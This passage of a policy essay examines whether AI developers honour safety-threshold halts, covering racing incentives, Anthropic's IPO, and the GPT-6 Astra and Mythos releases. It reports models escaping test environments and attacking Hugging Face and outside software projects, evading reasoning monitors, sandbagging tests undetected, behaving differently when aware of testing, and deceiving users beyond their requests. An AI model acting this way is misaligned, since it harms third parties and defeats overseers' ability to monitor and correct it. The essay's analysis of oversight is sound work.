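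In one numerical case from this middle range, the leader slows down for a while but the rival races throughout. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start, so it prefers to race even though the difference is only about 1.5 percent. If the rival would also slow down once it caught up, the leader would do better by slowing. A believable promise could therefore help by changing what a rival expects. Restraint is harder to sustain when models are hidden and firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone responds. In part of the middle range, restraint survives only if the delay is short.

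*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a simpler game. If players must choose between always playing safe and always playing unsafe, mutual safe play becomes stable only when the maximum risk of disaster from unsafe play reaches about 52 percent. Mutual unsafe play remains stable until that risk reaches about 92 percent.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares one company's restraint with a rule for all companies. In its model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A disaster at any lab would wipe out the value of all three, but arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. In a pessimistic scenario where racing labs face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a racing lab accepts another month's delay only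 if it reduces a measure of accumulated danger by 8.3 percentage points, because the lab counts only a third of the danger and fears losing the prize. Under a common rule that serves the labs' joint interest, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule and the others respond as they please, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If the rule binds all three, it falls to 6 percent. Gan concludes that one lab's restraint achieves only 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would, and that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. But a drop of 18 percentage points is large, and it counts against the claim that stopping alone is pointless. The size of the drop depends partly on the assumption that each lab adds its own separate share of the danger. If a rival's model would cause the same disaster anyway, as in the 60 percent example,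 one lab's restraint helps less. All these numbers illustrate how the incentives work and don't forecast what real companies will do.

### The money at stake

The worked example's $10 billion is small beside the sums now involved. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which registered its shares for public sale, is dated 26 October. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company went public on 19 November in an offering of about $81 billion, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. At that value, each 1 percent fall in the share price costs shareholders $17.5 billion. Anthropic's investors would now learn within minutes what a halt had cost them, while a private company's investors might learn at the next funding round.

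Computing is the other large sum. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer on AI, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, and its cash flow for the first half of the year was $3.9 billion. Money that a company has already spent, or must pay whatever it does, is not in itself a reason to continue, but a long halt would cut the revenue it was counting on to make its payments. A short halt of one model would create less pressure, since the same chips can run older models for paying customers.

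According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Halting internal use would therefore interrupt the plan that investors have just funded.

Many AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so the people who run the tests, write up the results and interpret them may all lose money if a model fails. Mowshowitz notes that at Anthropic, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no such stake.

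Anthropic's directors have some legal protection if they order a costly halt, because the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to discount the stock. Anthropic's IPO filing also devotes 90 pages to risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reported that the filing includes the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After such a warning, a shareholder could hardly claim to have bought stock without knowing that the company might one day stop. But the same warning would help the company defend itself against shareholders if it went on and disaster followed.

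### How an unclear test gets a convenient reading

These pressures can affect a decision even if nobody lies. Suppose a firm would halt if the chance of catastrophe were above 1.75 percent, and its own experts put that chance between 0.5 and 3 percent. The decision then depends on which part of the range its leaders find most convincing. They can ask for more tests, give more weight to the expert who thinks the tests exaggerate the danger, or decide that a troubling result came from a flaw in the experiment. Each step may be reasonable, but the decision is biased if they examine alarming results more closely than reassuring ones.

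Experience tends to reinforce the habit of continuing past a threshold. If doing so carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, a firm will see no catastrophe 99 times out of 100, and the people who argued for caution will seem to have been wrong. A needless halt, by contrast, visibly hurts the firm right away.

Outsiders cannot easily correct the error. Anterola and colleagues argue that when nobody outside can audit a threshold, a company can justify the release it wants while claiming to meet commitments similar to its competitors', and that this puts pressure on competitors to match it. Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also recommended making the rules slow to change, for example by waiting two years before a new rule takes effect. Most frontier safety policies do neither. Their thresholds are verbal descriptions,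 and Anthropic amended its policy twice in April 2026.

Both weaknesses reduce the penalty for continuing development. A company can change an awkward promise before a model triggers it, which probably damages trust less than breaking it, especially if the company is open about the change, as Anthropic was with version 3.0. Breaking a vague promise also carries little penalty because nobody can prove the breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that when reviewers scored twelve companies on whether their policies would pause development if safeguards fell short, the best four got 50 percent and the other eight got 25 percent or less. xAI, one of the top four, had promised only that it "may temporarily" shut down a system.

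### Reasons to keep the promise

A developer also has substantial reasons to halt. The $6 billion penalty in the worked example is about a third of 1 percent of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading. A company that sells its models to banks, hospitals and governments could easily lose more than that if customers concluded that its safety claims were worthless. But a real halt might also cost far more than $10 billion, so the penalty has to be compared with the cost of halting. In the example, it has to be at least 60 percent of that cost. A penalty that large is plausible for a delay of a few weeks, but much less so for stopping a company's main line of research for a year.

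Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and a careful one can also succeed commercially. If customers reward safety, halting costs less than it seems, because the firm regains some of the lost sales through its reputation. But customers can reward only what they can observe. They will notice a delayed launch or a public incident, but not whether a company interpreted an ambiguous biology test too generously.

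Liability can increase the share of the harm that a firm bears. If courts or insurers made the firm in the example bear 35 percent of the expected harm instead of 20, its cost of going on would rise to $10 billion, the same as the cost of halting, and any larger share would make halting cheaper. But a company can't pay out more than it has. A developer worth $100 billion could cover at most 5 percent of a $2 trillion catastrophe, whatever a court ordered. Liability is therefore better at deterring moderate harms than the extreme ones that thresholds are meant to prevent.

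Fear of regulation gives a developer the most reason to keep its promise when a new law seems likely. A broken promise could persuade legislators that voluntary policies have failed, and the resulting rules might cost the developer more than the halt would have. But its rivals would have to obey the same rules, so the developer would bear only part of the damage. The threat is also weak where governments are reluctant to regulate. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed, as Gan notes.

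Employees may be the strongest check on a developer, because they see results that customers and regulators do not. Many of them joined because of the company's promises, and a developer that broke one to keep up with rivals could lose its best researchers and fall behind anyway. Concern about the pace of development is also widespread in the field. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a 2026 letter urging the US government to support tools for slowing frontier AI. But signing a letter about the whole industry is easier than opposing a release at one's own company when one's shares are at stake. A stock market listing may help, since employees who can sell their shares have less to lose by objecting or leaving.

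## What did developers do when a model crossed a threshold?

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models that had, or might have, crossed a danger threshold. The table lists the main cases. In each one, the developer itself decided who could use the model and with what safeguards.

| Model | Threshold | What the developer concluded | What it held back |
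|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | ASL-3, for help with weapons | Could not rule it out | Nothing announced |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | High, for biology | Treated it as crossed, without proof | Nothing announced |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind, August 2025) | Early warning, for weapons | Warning level reached | Nothing announced |
| OpenAI's first High model for cyberattacks (February 2026) | High, for cyberattacks | Treated it as crossed | Some hacking abilities, except for vetted users |
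| Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | None announced | Too risky for general release | General release |
| Astra (OpenAI, August to September 2026) | Critical, for cyberattacks | Could not rule it out, then confirmed it | Some training and internal use; release; the strongest hacking abilities |

### Releasing a model that might be over the threshold

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 did not settle whether the model could substantially help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, which was the threshold for ASL-3. Tests of its earlier models had ruled this out. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards on the day it released the model, mainly filters against weapons advice and tighter security for the weights. It called the step precautionary and said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. It announced no halt, and its own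 leaders judged the safeguards sufficient.

Under this new "cannot rule out" standard, a developer adds safeguards unless it can show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Most thresholds, read literally, require safeguards only once a model has the ability. The difference mattered in 2025 because the tests were crude, and a company that waited for proof of the ability might have released several more models before it had any.

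OpenAI soon took the same approach to biology. In June 2025, as its models neared the High threshold, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In July it released ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI treated the model as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

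Google DeepMind sets an alert at a test score below the capability threshold, as a buffer. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert level for weapons in August. Neither result meant that the model had crossed the threshold, and Google DeepMind released both models.

The three companies may have delayed these models privately, since engineers can finish the safeguards while a model is still in training. In any case, caution at this level cost them relatively little revenue. A filter that wrongly blocks some biology questions inconveniences a few researchers, but the company can still sell the product to everyone else. The same standard costs much more at a threshold that requires the company to stop development. OpenAI first faced that situation with Astra.

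### Two models with similar skills and different releases

OpenAI released its first model with a High rating for cyberattacks in February 2026. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026) dates the announcement to 5 February and mentions a pilot of "trusted access", which lets vetted security specialists use the model for work it refuses to do for other people. OpenAI has since kept to this approach of selling the model widely while restricting what most customers can do with it.

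The approach depends on safeguards that hold up under attack. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, spent six hours attacking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for many different requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own testers had confirmed the fix. But *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that AISI could not properly test the final version. OpenAI still released the model, and its framework did not require AISI's agreement.

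Anthropic had made a very different decision about a similar model earlier that month. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found it a step up from previous frontier models, especially in multi-stage simulated attacks. Transformer judged GPT-5.5 to be only slightly less capable of carrying out a cyberattack than Mythos Preview.

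Their thresholds do not explain the difference. Anthropic's thresholds covered weapons and automated AI research, so it appears to have done more than its policy required when it restricted a model because of the model's hacking skills.

Anthropic may not have sacrificed much. Sam Altman, chief executive of its rival OpenAI, called the company's warnings "clearly incredible marketing" and compared them to announcing a bomb and then selling the shelter. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but trades on some private markets at around that time valued Anthropic at as much as $1 trillion, so investors do not seem to have thought the restriction did it serious harm. Central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States worried that they were falling behind the American organisations that had access.

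Limiting which customers get access also doesn't prevent theft or leaks. Transformer reported a leak involving Mythos the same week and doubted that Anthropic's security was good enough to protect a model with such abilities.

The restriction has lasted, at least for the strongest versions. Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June. Its head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it, according to Axios' later article *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that on 1 September Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 for general use and reserved Mythos 5.1 for organisations it had picked.

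### OpenAI suspects that Astra is Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it meets either of two conditions. Under the first, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Under the second, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

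On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which it was still developing, and it announced this the next day. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls, including isolated test environments, limited network access and encryption of the model's weights. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training, for risky behaviour, and a security team could interrupt that work. Before any release, OpenAI would test its safeguards more heavily and ask government agencies and some AI safety organisations to test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

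It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks and tightened its controls after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, OpenAI staff had told a security conference that the company was slowing research to improve security. The suspicion about Astra led to further controls. From 7 August, for example, OpenAI used software tools to monitor every use of Astra, whereas the earlier rule had covered only training and evaluations.

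On 18 August OpenAI reported that some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, but that many tasks remained paused. It was moving safety work to the new systems first. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, was also on hold. That run was intended for a future version of Astra, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said in the same announcement that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Some smaller training runs were still on hold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) both give 3 September as the release date. According to the announcement quoted in Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model went first to a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying ChatGPT users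 over the following days.

Astra went on sale 27 days after OpenAI first reported its suspicion. OpenAI had not published an earlier release date, so the 27 days do not measure how long it delayed the release.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

The most direct evidence came from a test in which OpenAI's own experts set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, reports that Astra broke through the browser's defences in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it succeeded against the public version after another 12 hours. Astra also broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

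The automated test results were harder to interpret. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had partly memorised the test material. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded only by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unreported flaws.

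Irregular, an outside security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none in the hardest group and never succeeded against a target with all its defences in place. Irregular still thought that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

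OpenAI could have cited Irregular's result to justify rating Astra only High, since the Critical threshold concerns hardened systems. Instead it gave more weight to its own, more alarming tests, even though a High rating would have been more convenient. The Critical rating may have helped advertise the model, but it exposed OpenAI to much closer scrutiny.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI's framework requires a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that failed to meet the new controls and continued the rest.

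OpenAI can reasonably argue that it was never required to halt. Until 1 September it had found only that Astra might be Critical, and by the time it confirmed the rating, it had the safeguards that made a halt unnecessary. It had also slowed down when it only suspected that Astra was Critical, which is safer than continuing at full speed until the evidence is complete.

On this interpretation, though, the halt clause might never apply. A company that suspects a model is Critical controls when it builds the safeguards and when it confirms the rating, so it can build the safeguards first. OpenAI resumed the largest training run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, which shows how little depended on the confirmation.

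A stricter interpretation would treat a model as Critical as soon as the company cannot rule out that it is, which is how OpenAI had applied the High threshold to ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI would then have had to halt all development of Astra on 7 August. The halt might still have been brief, because the notice of that day already listed new controls, and the framework has no standard for Critical models by which they could be judged inadequate.

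The system card describes the safeguards in some detail, but it summarizes a full internal report that OpenAI kept private, in part because some of its contents could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold those details, but OpenAI could still publish the standard that the safeguards had to meet.

The restart also leaves it unclear what the pause achieved. OpenAI disclosed that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August and that the model had shown "unprecedented performance" on its benchmarks. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, four days into training OpenAI had about 10,000 copies of the model working together on a famous mathematical problem, and they finished on 5 September. Mowshowitz points out that nobody could have known by then whether the model was safe to use this way, and concludes that such pauses will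 not mean much if a company can move a generation ahead in days.

That conclusion goes a little too far. A three-week pause can be worthwhile if the company uses it to fix the systems it will use to train every later model, and OpenAI did rebuild much of its research environment. But new controls on the training systems don't replace evidence about the new model itself, and OpenAI had only a few days to collect any.

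### The case that the rule worked

OpenAI did much of what supporters of these policies had hoped for. It disclosed a worrying result within a day and accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research" while Anthropic was preparing a competing release. Monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios thought this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks.

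The restrictions on the released model also made a large difference. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed 2.4 percent of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack, while the version for vetted defenders completed 92 percent. OpenAI at first limited even that version to a small group, and acknowledged to reporters that the limits would block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* says that Astra shipped without the part that earned it the rating.

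The ordinary version of Astra was also harder to trick into giving forbidden hacking help. It refused 91.5 percent of such requests in one set of tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. These figures make Astra look somewhat better than it is, because OpenAI had chosen attacks designed to defeat earlier models. The tests also left out the additional filters that customers face. Four private firms tested the safeguards too. They had more information about how the filters responded than an ordinary user would, and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

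### The case that OpenAI marked its own work

OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, designed the safeguards and judged them sufficient. According to the system card, the internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership made the decision. In April, Transformer had complained about GPT-5.5 that the public was relying on a company "grading its own homework". OpenAI used the same procedure for Astra, a more dangerous model.

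The US government also tested Astra and, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked for no changes. This does little to reassure Mowshowitz, who thinks the people running the government's tests do not understand what is going on. The testers may have had better reasons for asking for no changes than he allows, but outsiders can't tell without a published assessment.

The most serious doubts concern what Astra might do without any malicious user. OpenAI named this as one of the two dangers its safeguards had to cover. It built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a very hard hacking task and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, with its safeguards off, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of the tests. OpenAI reported that Astra never tried, and cited the result as evidence that Astra was its best-aligned model,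 meaning the one most likely to behave as its developers intend.

AISI tested Astra before release in a similar simulation and got a much worse result. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 attempts, or 12 percent. For instance, it used false identities to try to get malicious code into other people's software projects. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. In a further set of simulations, published in late September, the rate was 29.2 percent (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI found that Astra did this more often than OpenAI's previous models.

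AISI's simulations involved no real systems, and for the pre-release tests it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The results are therefore better evidence about the model than about the whole set of safeguards. Astra often wrote that its surroundings looked simulated, so it may have attacked only because it thought the targets were fake. AISI is studying this possibility, but it noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions. A model's belief that its surroundings are simulated therefore offers limited reassurance.

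Awareness of being tested also makes good results harder to trust. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41 percent of samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, suspects that OpenAI may have trained away particular kinds of misbehaviour without changing the motives behind them. OpenAI's head of alignment, Kai Chen, replied that the improvements came from general techniques developed long before the Hugging Face incident, and that the company had added the test only afterwards. Greenblatt guesses that Astra is better aligned than Sol, but he doubts that OpenAI's evidence establishes this.

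OpenAI accepted part of this criticism. On 9 September, six days after the release, it revised the system card to say that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. The correction was honest, but it concerned evidence OpenAI had relied on when it decided to release the model.

One of the main safeguards has also weakened. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and Astra is better than Sol at keeping incriminating thoughts out of it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage, it sometimes succeeded. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI saw this behavior mostly when it had told Astra to do it, and Astra broke fewer rules than Sol overall.

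Hidden underperformance would also affect the thresholds. OpenAI placed Astra below Critical for biology and below High for AI research, both partly because of its test scores. A model that concealed its abilities would also get low scores. There is no sign that Astra did so on these tests, but the "cannot rule out" standard becomes much more demanding if a low score can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

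The evidence supports the claim that the rule changed OpenAI's behaviour more strongly than the claim that the safeguards were sufficient. Irregular tested what the model could do, while AISI and Apollo tested how it behaved, and their results gave OpenAI reasons for doubt. None of the three could block the release, and OpenAI has not published how bad their results would have had to be to stop it.

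### Delays, restrictions and no abandoned models

In the public record, none of these threshold crossings led a developer to abandon a model. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards, restricted some abilities to vetted customers and, with Astra, paused part of the work for several weeks. The record is incomplete because a company can drop an unfinished model without telling anyone, so outsiders are most likely to miss the cases in which a threshold had the greatest effect.

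Restricted access probably explains much of the pattern, because it lets the company keep selling the model. OpenAI priced Astra the same as Anthropic's Fable models, according to Willison, and could sell it to millions of people who did not want to hack browsers. Restricting access works well when most customers do not need the dangerous ability. It would help little if the danger came from the model's general competence, or from the company using it to build the next model.

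In all these cases, too, the developer believed that it could have adequate safeguards ready within weeks, so keeping the promise meant sacrificing far less than giving up the model would have. We can therefore learn little from these cases about what a company would do if the safeguards needed a year or did not exist. The nearest evidence is that Anthropic dropped the unilateral pause in version 3.0 of its policy, before any model had reached the levels that the company doubted it could meet.

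OpenAI came closer to abandoning a model later in September 2026, when it pulled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra (Young, 2026, *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*). It pulled the release because of the model's behavior in safety tests, and did not announce that the model had crossed any new capability threshold.

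## When have developers stopped without a threshold telling them to?

The halt of GPT-6.1 Astra is one of several by companies that no capability threshold required to stop. Some followed an incident, and others happened because managers decided that a model or its safeguards weren't good enough.

| Halt | What prompted it | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | A wish for more safety tests | Release | About three weeks |
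| OpenAI's July 2026 pause | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | The attack and the suspicion about Astra | The run | Until 28 August 2026 |
| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | Another containment failure | Training of its most advanced models | 6 to 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in alignment tests | Release | Permanently, but a successor followed |
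| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | A decision to require a higher standard | Pretraining, the initial stage of training | At least six weeks |

In 2025, OpenAI was about to publish the weights of a model for anyone to download when its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch indefinitely for more safety tests. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes his explanation that once the weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back". OpenAI released the model on 5 August 2025. The delay cost the company little because it kept selling its other models.

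### OpenAI's pauses of July and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by barring its most capable models from any work in its research clusters that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed this work task by task to decide what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

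OpenAI's two-week training pause was the first time it had paused any part of its AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, and it also cited the evidence that Astra might be Critical. Judging by the dates, the attack seems to have mattered more at first. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) puts the two-week pause in late July, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until early August.

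OpenAI's smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, Fortune reported. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones, according to Liu (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Customers would therefore notice the delay only months afterwards, if at all. The disruption was greater inside OpenAI, whose head of safety and alignment research, Mia Glaese, said on 18 August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reported.

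The full cost of the July pause is hard to estimate. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI reportedly took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, so even the higher figure is about five hours of revenue. The lost research time was surely worth far more. OpenAI also had reason to hurry, since its revenue was growing more slowly than investors wanted, its quarterly operating loss had reached $12.3 billion, and Anthropic was taking in considerably more.

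On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, one of its agents again gained unauthorized internet access. Kahn concluded that the improvements OpenAI had announced in August were insufficient. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its controls and stopped training its most advanced models. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had red-teamed the system again.

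The September pause lasted between 6 and 11 days. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, after it had begun, and resumed training on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October.

OpenAI used some of that time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and the exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software. Outsiders have less evidence about how secure OpenAI's systems are now. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found other weaknesses in those systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told both groups that it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified the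 patches.

OpenAI did not stop selling models either. It launched two new ones, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the same week that it announced the September pause, according to the dates in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Still, this pause is better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to stop than the one in July, because the company had to admit, about three weeks after launching its most important product of the year, that its repairs had failed.

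### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, particularly at completing tasks without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

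These two faults are especially serious in a model designed to work alone. Users may not find out what it did unless they check its work, but having to check every step leaves them little benefit from an autonomous agent. Businesses might not have wanted such a model, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. The decision is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a model that customers wanted and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

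OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against what a model as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra might do on its own, but it sets no level of deception at which a release must stop. The standard that Astra failed to meet was therefore a matter of judgement.

OpenAI gave up the launch but not its whole investment, since it would use the same base model for further research, according to Davis's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (2026), a short summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so it had a replacement on sale within two months of the planned launch date. Even so, it cancelled a nearly finished flagship product for safety reasons and said so publicly, which it had not done in any of the threshold cases.

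### Anthropic delays its next model

When OpenAI announced its July pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic later announced a longer delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

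Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the delay, and he described it as a decision "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". If his account is accurate, this is the only halt in the table not prompted by a failure or an imminent release. The delay also went further than his September proposal, in which companies would slow down together, with government support. Anthropic will judge its own progress and extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

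Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic leads its American rivals by three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese rival. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks now represents roughly as much progress as twelve weeks did then.

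The delay may set Anthropic back less than it seems. It affects only the initial stage of training, so Anthropic can keep selling its current models and refining any that have already passed that stage. OpenAI had also just lost 20 to 25 days to its July and September pauses, roughly half of what Anthropic was giving up, although they affected different kinds of training.

A company that is a few months ahead can delay for six weeks without losing first place. Such a delay fits the promise in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which applies only when the company thinks it is leading. It is much weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do in second place. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he did not say in that passage what evidence would persuade it.

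Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to improve the capabilities of later models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei described this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit. He suggested a law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next.

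The waiting period has a fixed length, so an employee or outside evaluator with enough access could tell whether the company had kept to it. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and the rule covers only one use of them. The rule would not have stopped a company from doing what OpenAI did in early September, when it ran about 10,000 copies of a four-day-old model on a math problem.

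### Were the halts more than publicity?

All training pauses so far have been short, and the company that started each one could also end it. Axios noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing". One participant in the internet forum discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* observed that OpenAI had paused only some of its training, and only for two weeks.

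The timing also made people suspicious. Just over a week before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders warned AI companies that the Senate might act if they did not slow down, according to TechSpot. Anthropic's announcement came 11 days after its shares began trading and a few weeks before a new Congress was due to take office. A company that expects regulation may hope that a voluntary pause will make lawmakers more lenient. The pause can still be worthwhile, but a company with that motive might not repeat it once the political pressure fades.

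Liu reports a more cynical theory about OpenAI, that laboratories could start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, and that outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. On 28 August, OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest run and began training a model that soon produced results the company called unprecedented. This counts against the theory in OpenAI's case, because a failed run is unlikely to have been followed so quickly by the company's most capable model yet.

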